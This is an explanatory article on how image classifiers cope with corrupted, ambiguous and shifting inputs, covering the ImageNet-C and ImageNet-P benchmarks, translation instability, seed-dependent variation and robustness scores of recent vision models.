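# How neural networks respond to corrupted, ambiguous and changing inputs

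## Corrupted, ambiguous and changing inputs: the basic concepts

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from its training and test data. Neural networks, the models behind most current systems for recognising images, speech and text, often do well on clean test data but make errors on inputs that are noisy, blurred, misspelt or ambiguous. Sometimes an attacker has designed the input to cause the error, but ordinary causes are usually enough, such as fog on a road, a cheap microphone or a season that the training data did not cover. Most of the concepts for studying these errors come from research on image classifiers, and they are still easiest to learn with images.

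### From a photograph to a probability

A classifier is a program that takes an input and picks one answer from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might sort photographs from a camera at the edge of a wood into fox, dog and deer. Developers can train a neural network to do this rather than writing rules for telling a fox from a dog. They collect many correctly labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels.

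For a new photograph the network computes one score per label. A formula known as the softmax, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give as the usual method, turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all labels j.

Scores of 2 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for deer become probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier outputs "fox", and its confidence, meaning the highest probability, is 66.5%. The probabilities over the listed labels always add up to 100%, so even a photograph of a badger is assigned probabilities for fox, dog and deer that total 100%.

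Developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, the labelled examples that they set aside at random and did not use for training. This test can guarantee only average performance on future data from the same distribution, that is, from the same source with the same mix of cases (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*).

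A new test set can differ from the original even when it is collected in nearly the same way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. Chance cannot explain the drop on ImageNet, because with 10,000 new photographs it accounts for only about one point either way. Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to slightly harder images, because they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old tests still showed which models were better, although they overstated how accurate each one was.

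### Three sources of trouble

Suppose the camera photographs a fox at dusk. The low light makes the picture grainy, and the fox's movement blurs its outline. Both are examples of corruption, which is naturally occurring degradation that damages the information in the input. A person would still say "fox". Researchers who add artificial noise or blur to test images keep the original labels because they assume people would still recognize what the images show.

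Suppose the photograph is now sharp, but a hedge hides everything except a reddish flank that could belong to a fox or a dog. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, define an input x as truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P describes the world and not any particular model. They call an image with no correct label, such as the badger, invalid rather than ambiguous.

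Low confidence is a poor guide to ambiguity in this sense. Weiss and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf classifier on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits and took the 300 for which it spread its probabilities most widely. They inspected these by eye and found only 18 that a person might read in two ways. They admit that their choice was subjective, but the gap between 18 and 300 is large. The rest included invalid images and clear digits for which the classifier failed to give any one label a high probability.

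Under changing conditions, the mix of inputs moves away from the one that the developers sampled, even though no single photograph is faulty. Snow falls and the camera's pictures turn white, or a farm opens nearby and dogs become more common than foxes. The general term is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a model was trained and the data it receives in use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, mention time of day, season and popular trends as everyday causes. In that broad sense, a batch of blurred photographs is also a distribution shift, but changing conditions involve change over time, so a classifier that worked in July can fail in January without having been modified.

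The boundaries between these concepts are not sharp. Enough blur will make a clear image of a fox ambiguous, so that it could show a fox or another animal. We can then no longer assume that the original label still applies.

### Which errors a better model could avoid

If people still recognise the fox through the grain, the information must be in the picture, and a better model could use it. A model can also get better at handling snow if developers add winter photographs to the training data. But the half-hidden flank could belong to either a fox or a dog. If 60% of all photographs that look exactly like this one show a fox and 40% show a dog, the best possible answer is "fox", and it will be wrong 40% of the time. In general, no model can have a lower error on an input x than 1 − max P(c | x), which is one minus the share of the most likely label. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*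 (2026) takes this bound from the textbook theory of pattern recognition. A model can still usefully report the 60% and 40%.

The technical literature calls uncertainty epistemic when more data or better training would remove it, and aleatoric when they would not. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that what counts as irreducible often depends on the kind of model chosen, and that a richer model may resolve some of what looked like noise. It also depends on the input, so a claim that no model could avoid an error applies only to models given the same input. A classifier that also received the previous frame, in which the whole fox was visible, would face no ambiguity.

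How to handle a difficult input depends on whether it is unfamiliar or ambiguous. More training examples help with unfamiliar inputs but not with ambiguous ones, which need a second photograph or a person's judgement. The tools for telling them apart are specialised. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors, programs that flag inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong, and found that those best at detecting ambiguous inputs were worse at detecting invalid and unfamiliar ones, and vice versa.

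### Average case and worst case

"Robust" has two quite different technical meanings. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separated them before building ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially damaged photographs. Let f be the classifier, D the distribution of inputs x with correct labels y, and C a set of corruptions c, such as blur or fog, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is

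E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

This measure is the probability that the model still answers correctly when a randomly chosen corruption is applied to a random input. Because it is an average, it can hide poor performance on a single corruption. A model with 90% accuracy on fourteen corruptions and 10% on a fifteenth scores nearly 85%, but it would be wrong about 90% of the time for someone whose camera produces the fifteenth.

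Adversarial robustness replaces the average by a minimum:

min_{‖δ‖ < b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y ).

Here δ is a change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size and b is a small budget. The formula finds the change within the budget that is most harmful to this particular model and gives the model's accuracy under that change. As written, it applies the same δ to every input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a version that lets the change differ from input to input: the probability that an input lies farther than a distance ε from the nearest error. We can estimate average robustness by drawing samples, but computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard for each test image, as Ford and colleagues note, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

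### A classifier simple enough to predict

For a linear classifier one can calculate both quantities by hand. It has two possible answers and one score,

s = w·x + b,

where x is the list of input numbers (the pixels), w a list of weights and b a constant (no longer the budget above). A positive score means "fox", a negative one "dog". Now add to every pixel an independent random amount from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with standard deviation σ. The weighted sum of these amounts is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The answer flips when the sum pushes the score past zero, and the probability of that is

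Φ( −|s| / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t.

Take |s| = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2. The table gives the chance of a flip for four levels of noise.

| Noise σ | Argument of Φ | Chance that the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2 | 2% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 16% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 2 | −0.25 | 40% |

Even in this model, the flip rate does not rise in proportion to the noise. Doubling the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the flips by seven, but doubling it again only about doubles them, and with ever more noise the rate approaches 50%. The curve is still smooth, though, it never falls as noise increases, and two numbers determine it completely.

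The example also shows how much the average case can differ from the worst case. The distance from the input to the boundary between the two answers is |s| / ‖w‖ = 0.5, so a change slightly longer than that, straight toward the boundary, always flips the answer. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on each of them has a typical length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, but it flips the answer only 16% of the time, because nearly all of it is in directions that don't affect the answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved more generally that, to flip the answer of a linear classifier with d input numbers, random noise has to be on the order of √d times as large as the worst-case change.

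Deep networks stack many layers of such sums with nonlinear steps between them, so their boundaries curve and no single w applies to every input. The direction that most affects the output, and the sensitivity along it, vary from one photograph to the next. Fawzi and colleagues could extend their result to nonlinear classifiers only where the boundary is nearly flat. That condition may be realistic in practice, since Ford and colleagues found that several real networks came close to the linear prediction under Gaussian noise.

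For other corruptions, they call the relationship "more complicated". One reason is that the formula assumes every pixel changes independently, so that most of the changes cancel in the sum. Fog, blur and compression alter neighbouring pixels together, in a way that depends on what the picture shows. Their effects can add up instead of cancelling, and σ no longer describes them, so one has to measure them by running the network on the corrupted images.

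### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call a network's output unpredictable may mean any of four things: a tiny change in the input alters the answer, the size of the error does not match how damaged the input looks, equally accurate models disagree, or the network's confidence stays high when it is wrong. A model can have one of these faults without the others.

A tiny change to an image can change a network's answer. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy images, and it labelled one noisy photograph "space shuttle" with 99% confidence. After ordinary JPEG compression, which leaves differences that a person can hardly see, it labelled the same photograph "submarine" with 52% confidence. Measuring this instability means comparing the model's answers with each other rather than with the truth, so Hendrycks and Dietterich define perturbation robustness as the probability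 that the answer stays the same under a small everyday change. A classifier can score perfectly on this measure without being accurate, for example by labelling every image "deer".

Severity is the strength of a corruption on a scale set by a benchmark's designers, and a network's error does not necessarily rise with it. In the compression case, a nearly invisible difference reduced the same network's accuracy on a whole set of noisy images from 57% to 10%. D'Amour and colleagues tested a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet-C images at the highest of five severity levels. Its accuracy was 61% under changed brightness, 20% under pixelation and 9% under changed contrast.

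To see whether equally accurate models agree, the same researchers trained that network 50 times, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. On clean images, the 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On severely pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and clean accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better. The spread depended on the type of corruption, and was only 0.3 points under changed brightness. These results are compatible with the stable ranking that Recht and colleagues found, because their models ranged from about 21% to 83% in original accuracy. Differences that large survive a modest shift, unlike differences of a tenth of a point.

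How well a model's confidence warns of errors depends partly on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A small gap is not enough, because, as Ovadia and colleagues observe, a model that returned the overall frequency of each label for every input would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about any particular input.

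For an ordinary ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images, the median calibration gap was 10 points, and a quarter of the corrupted sets had gaps above 16. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number fitted on clean data, reduced the median only to 7. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks reduced it to 3 but took ten times as much computation.

Newer models have reduced this problem but not solved it. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. However, methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on data similar to the training data.

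Confidence also gives more warning of some problems than of others. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared image corruption with unseen subtypes, such as an arctic fox shown to a classifier that learned "fox" from red foxes. For the same loss of accuracy, average confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and by 9.9 under unfamiliar subtypes. An operator who monitors confidence is therefore more likely to notice corruption, such as that caused by a dirty lens, than unfamiliar subtypes.

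## ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P: measuring errors and changed answers

Researchers have no formula for predicting how fog or compression will affect a deep network, so they add corruptions such as these to labelled photographs and count the network's errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich standardised this test in ImageNet-C, partly to stop researchers from reporting only the corruptions on which their network did well. Their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how often a network changes its answer between nearly identical images, regardless of whether its answers are right.

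### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C starts from the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that apply 15 corruptions, in four groups, to these photographs. Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras or image files.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
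| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing toward the object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 settings and 3.75 million test images. The severities range from almost harmless to levels that can destroy most of the picture. The programs randomize the damage where possible, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example.

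Researchers may test on these images but should not train on them, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Training on one kind of blur often fails to help with another, so a network trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning methods: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

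### Corruption error

Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums running over the five severities.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. A lower mCE is better. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, serves as a measure of difficulty. It got 56.5% of images wrong under changed brightness but 92.3% under impulse noise. Dividing by its errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

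ResNet-50, from 2015, gets 23.9% of clean images wrong. Its corruption error is lowest for brightness, at 57, which means it made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on those images. AlexNet got 56.5% of them wrong, so ResNet-50 got about 32% wrong. Its corruption error is highest for glass blur, at 89, which means it got about 74% of those images wrong. Its mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15 corruptions is 76.7.

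Without the division, the network's average error across all corruptions is about 61%, against 79% for AlexNet. The network therefore classified only about two in five corrupted photographs correctly, compared with three in four clean ones.

A low mCE can simply reflect a network that is good at everything, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a measure of how much worse the network gets:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet, clean].

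The relative mCE is again the average over 15 corruptions. The table gives both measures for ResNet-50 on six of them. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's error | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% | 79 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% | 132 |
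| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% | 104 |
| Elastic | 64.6% | 85 | 55% | 146 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 74% | 126 |

The two measures rank ResNet-50 and AlexNet in opposite orders on JPEG compression. ResNet-50 made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on compressed images, but its accuracy fell 23 points from compression, while AlexNet's fell only 17.

### Did networks become more robust?

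Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a series of networks in this way, all of them trained only on clean images.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
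| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by 23 points while the relative mCE rose by 5, because ResNet-50 had a lower error on clean images but corruption increased its error slightly more. On average, corruption raised AlexNet's error by 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%, and ResNet-50's by 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" over those years.

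The claim of no progress holds for percentage points of accuracy lost, but not for the share of accuracy kept. Relative CE subtracts clean error from corrupted error, and a more accurate network has more correct answers to lose. If a corruption made every photograph unreadable, ResNet-50 would get a relative CE of about 135 only because its clean error is lower. AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, and ResNet-50 kept about 51%.

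The last three networks in the table improved on both measures. DenseNet and ResNeXt combine the outputs of their layers in more ways than a ResNet does. DenseNet-121 made fewer errors than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, despite making more on clean ones. So as early as 2018, accuracy on clean images did not fully determine accuracy on corrupted images.

Because ImageNet-C covers many kinds of corruption, it also exposes remedies that help with one kind but do harm on others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise-removal program in front of ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, an increase that a benchmark of only noisy images would have missed. They suspect that the program also removed fine detail from images without noise, which cancelled the gains on the noisy ones.

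### Counting changed answers with ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P consists of sequences of more than 30 frames. Each sequence is made from one validation photograph, and neighbouring frames differ very little. In a translation sequence, for example, the photograph slides from right to left one pixel at a time. The sequences cover ten kinds of change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale.

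The flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's top answer changes. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP = 1 / (m(n − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j 1[ f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1}) ],

where i runs over the sequences, j over frames 2 to n of sequence i, and 1[…] is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree.

Suppose a fox slides across ten frames and a network answers as follows.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
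|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | fox | fox | fox | dog | fox | fox | fox | deer | deer | deer |

The answer flips at three of the nine steps, between frames 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 7 and 8, so the flip probability is 33%. A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. If AlexNet changed its answer at six of the nine steps, this network's flip rate would be 50%. The mean flip rate, or mFR, is the average flip rate over the ten kinds of change.

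In noise sequences, each frame after the first adds fresh noise to the same clean photograph, so the benchmark compares each one with the clean first frame rather than with the previous frame. Counted this way, the sequence above would have four flips in nine comparisons, or 44%.

ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0, so it was much steadier than AlexNet, but the underlying flip probabilities are still high for changes that a person would hardly notice. AlexNet changed its answer at 11.0% of one-pixel translation steps. ResNet-50's flip rate on those sequences is 44, which means it changed its answer at 4.8% of steps, or once or twice as a photograph moved 30 pixels. Small changes of scale caused more changes of answer, with ResNet-18 giving a new one at 15.6% of those steps.

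More accurate networks did not always give steadier answers. VGG-19 made more errors than ResNet-50 on both clean and corrupted images, yet its flip rate under translation was slightly lower, at 41 against 44. The comparison can also depend on which score is used. Hendrycks and Dietterich devised a second score, the top-5 distance, which measures how much a network's five most likely answers get reshuffled. Adding batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values between layers, lowered VGG-19's mFR from 66.9 to 65.1 but raised its mean top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5. Neither score reflects how different the answers are, so a switch between two of ImageNet's many dog breeds counts as much as a switch from a dog to a submarine.

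### Why moving a picture by one pixel can change the answer

Translation is the most puzzling case, because the networks in these tests seem designed to ignore it. Azulay and Weiss (2018) explained the effect in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image, producing a grid of responses with high values wherever the pattern occurs. Many networks add up or average the last grid before choosing an answer. If the image shifts, the responses shift with it, so their sum should stay the same.

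The sum of a detector's responses would stay the same if the network kept every response. To save computation, however, networks discard many responses between layers, for instance by keeping only every second one. Suppose a row of seven responses is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the detector firing only at position 4. Keeping positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 leaves (0, 0, 0, 0). If the photograph moves by one pixel, so that the detector fires at position 3, the same step leaves (0, 1, 0, 0). The sum changes from 0 to 1, and later layers receive evidence of the pattern that they did not receive before.

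Networks repeat this step several times. The combined factor in Inception-ResNet-v2 is 60, so the design guarantees an unchanged answer only when the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 3,600. Azulay and Weiss also tried to classify images from the intermediate layers of several networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time when they used early layers, and more often when they used deeper ones.

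Signal engineers avoid this problem by blurring before they discard any values, which spreads each response into its neighbours. Azulay and Weiss worked through a small example with the same row of seven values.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector output | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| After blurring | (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0) | 16 and 16 |
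| After keeping every second value | (0, 4, 4, 0) | (1, 6, 1, 0) | 8 and 8 |
| After setting values below 5 to zero | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0, 0) | 0 and 6 |

Blurring keeps the sum the same until the last row, where a threshold brings the difference back. The same can happen in a deep network, which has a nonlinear step after nearly every layer. Networks with built-in blurring were steadier in the experiments, but a one-pixel shift could still change their answer about 15% of the time when the object appeared at an unfamiliar size.

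Developers routinely train on randomly placed crops of each photograph, but Azulay and Weiss found that this prevents small shifts from changing the answer only for pictures resembling the training set. Photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it, and almost all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are centred close-ups of the face. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the answer was near zero for test images that closely matched the training photographs, but approached 30% for the least typical ones. An operator can therefore foresee some of the instability by looking for small or oddly placed objects, even in sharp pictures.

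Across 1,000 photographs, ordinary crops gave flip probabilities between 5% and 14%, depending on the network. ResNet-50's 4.8% in ImageNet-P is at the bottom of that range. Shrinking the photographs and placing them on a black background raised the figures to between 11% and 29%. Removing the discarding step solves the problem. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, a network without it was perfectly steady and about as accurate as an ordinary one, but this approach takes too much computation to be practical for large images. These results are for networks of the 2010s, though *Lost in Translation* (2024) describes modern networks as still vulnerable to small realistic transformations.

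### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In those experiments, Azulay and Weiss tested two copies of ResNet-50 from different software packages. On the same kind of crops, one changed its answer 6% of the time and the other 14%. Their training may have differed in many ways, but even identical training can produce networks with different weaknesses, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with the 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier.

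They call the cause underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. For example, a network that relies on outlines and one that relies on fine texture both recognise a fox in a clean photograph. Clean photographs therefore don't contain enough information to choose between them, and the random seed determines which one the developer gets. Misleading training data cause a different, more familiar problem, in which every network trained on them learns the same wrong cue.

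To see whether more data would remove the effect, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with BiT, a much larger network first trained on 300 million photographs. They made 30 copies of one pretrained network and finished training each on ImageNet, varying only the seed and the random starting values of that last stage. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. All corruptions are at severity 5.

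| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every corruption, but the accuracy of its copies still varied much more on most corrupted images than on clean ones. Pixelation caused the largest differences between copies of ResNet-50, while contrast changes caused the largest between copies of BiT. A copy's accuracy on one corruption did not reliably predict its accuracy on another, so a developer who wants the best copy for blurred pictures has to test the copies on blurred pictures.

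Copies with the same accuracy also make different mistakes. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and about 51% of photographs in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

Researchers often test a new method by training one network with it and one without. On a single corruption, a gap of two points between them may come from the random seed alone. The mCE is probably steadier because it averages 75 settings, and deviations that are only weakly related partly cancel. However, D'Amour and colleagues published spreads for individual corruptions and not for the mCE.

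### Objections to the benchmark

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives some corruptions more influence than others. A one-point drop in a network's error lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for changed brightness and 1.1 points for impulse noise. This hardly affects ResNet-50's score, since dividing its average error by AlexNet's gives about 77%, almost the same as its mCE of 76.7.

The bigger difficulty is comparing scores between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do, and later benchmarks have used different ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, keeps the name mCE but divides by the errors of Gemma-3-12B on one set of questions and of Molmo2-8B on another. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images that change gradually, still divides by AlexNet's errors. mCE scores computed with different reference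 networks can't be compared directly.

Programs add the corruptions in ImageNet-C to photographs that people mostly took in decent conditions. Real fog thickens with distance, whereas the fog in ImageNet-C is a random texture spread over the picture, so a network may cope with one and not the other. The weights are also artificial, because the mCE counts frost and JPEG compression equally, although JPEG compression is far more common in photographs.

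Some of the images may be too damaged for a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to study ways of editing a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often hidden at that level. The figures of D'Amour and colleagues all come from severity 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave no human score for the benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a better network could avoid.

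Every ImageNet-C file is a lightly compressed JPEG, so an image from the Gaussian noise set contains some compression damage as well as noise. The experiment by Ford and colleagues showed how much barely visible compression can matter on noisy images. A laboratory that downloads the files is therefore running a slightly different test from one that adds the noise to its own copies of the photographs.

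Networks trained on web images pose the hardest problem to settle. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow any extra training data, as long as researchers state whether they trained on the benchmark's corruptions. That is easy to check for a few million curated photographs, but a collection of several billion web images is bound to include foggy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. It may also include some of the clean originals, since ImageNet's photographs came from the web. A good score still shows that the network handles the benchmark's corruptions well, but it is weaker evidence that the network can handle corruptions it wasn't trained on.

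### Scores in 2025, and whether size explains them

ImageNet-C scores have improved greatly since 2018. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's report on a network that learns from images without labels, gives a score of 19.6, the best in its comparison. ResNeXt-101 had 62.2. The table in *DINOv3* marks lower scores as better but does not name the measure. It is probably the mCE, in which case the average error on corrupted images is roughly 15 or 16%. If it is a plain error rate, the average error is 19.6%. The network's error on clean images is 11.6%, so corruption adds about 4 points in the first case and 8 in the second, compared with about 37 for ResNet-50.

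The test conditions account for some of that gap. The networks received images 448 or 512 pixels wide, about twice the usual width in 2018. Meta's researchers also kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. The scores in the table are therefore comparable with one another, but less so with older scores. Lower figures may also have been reported since 2025.

| Network | Approximate number of weights | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
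|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 19.6 | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 2 billion | 22.7 | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 1 billion | 24.1 | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 billion | 30.0 | 78.6% |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 31.2 | 69.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 billion | 33.0 | 71.9% |
| Franca | 1 billion | 40.0 | 54.5% |

DINOv2 clearly beats SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 12 points on ObjectNet (last column), whose photographs are unusual but undamaged. A low ImageNet-C score therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will handle unfamiliar images other than synthetic corruptions.

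Newer networks still have some of the old weaknesses. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blur, the corruption that hurt ResNet-50 most, reduced ImageNet accuracy by 9.4% in a large version of CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly under Gaussian noise at severity 3 and above and under shot noise at severity 4 and above. These were the only two corruptions with a consistent effect across the networks tested.

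Larger networks do not always score better. The largest in the table, EVA-CLIP, has the second-worst score. Web-DINO is as large as DINOv3 but scores worse, at 31.2 against 19.6, and the three networks with about a billion weights range from 24.1 to 40.0. In *DINOv2* (2023), the "huge" version of a network called MAE scored 61.4, while the smallest DINOv2 scored better, at 54.4, with a small fraction of the weights.

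Within one family, though, larger models do much better. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) lists ImageNet-C scores of 54.3, 42.8 and 31.4 for the small, base and large versions of DINOv2. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already found in 2018 that going from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-161 lowered the mCE from 73.4 to 66.4.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) estimated how robustness varies with network size and the amount of training data. They tested 36 networks and measured how often each one misclassified images it had classified correctly before they were changed. A tenfold increase in weights was associated with a failure rate 13.4 points lower, and a tenfold increase in training images with one 3.2 points lower. The changes included coloured masks and artistic renderings as well as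 ImageNet-C, so these figures don't describe ImageNet-C alone. Large networks also tend to have large training sets (the correlation was 0.59), so the effects of the two factors are hard to separate. Zimmerli and colleagues consider data quality, architecture and training objective more important than scale.

The 2024 comparison also suggests that a network does not need an enormous training set of its own. It introduces Proteus, a method that trains a new network to imitate DINOv2 using only the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, compared with the 142 million used to train DINOv2. The large version of Proteus scored 29.9 on ImageNet-C, slightly better than the 31.4 of the DINOv2 network of the same size, although its teacher was trained on the larger collection.

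## Training on one corruption and testing on another

A developer whose camera produces grainy pictures can add grain to the training photographs. Experiments published between 2016 and 2021 found that this works very well for the corruption added. Its effect on performance under other corruptions ranged from a large gain to a serious loss.

### People and networks on the same distorted images

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and networks classify images under twelve types of distortion. It grouped ImageNet's narrow categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car and bottle, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that limits further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Three to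 six students took part in each experiment, and the experiments totalled 82,880 trials.

The networks were ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ordinary photographs. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other kind of change, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. As the images got worse, people still used all 16 answers about equally often, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152, for example, answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong noise.

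These three networks date from 2014 and 2015, so the human lead over them is weak evidence about current networks. The second half of the study is more relevant today because it examines what a network learns from distorted training images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each distortion. The table gives accuracies at one intermediate distortion strength.

| Test images | People | Network trained on ordinary photographs | Network trained on this distortion |
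|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast cut to 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Only fine detail kept | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1% | 79.4% |

The specialised networks beat people by 10 to 43 points, so the distorted images still contained enough information to identify most objects, and an ordinary network could learn to use it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and had about ten minutes of practice.

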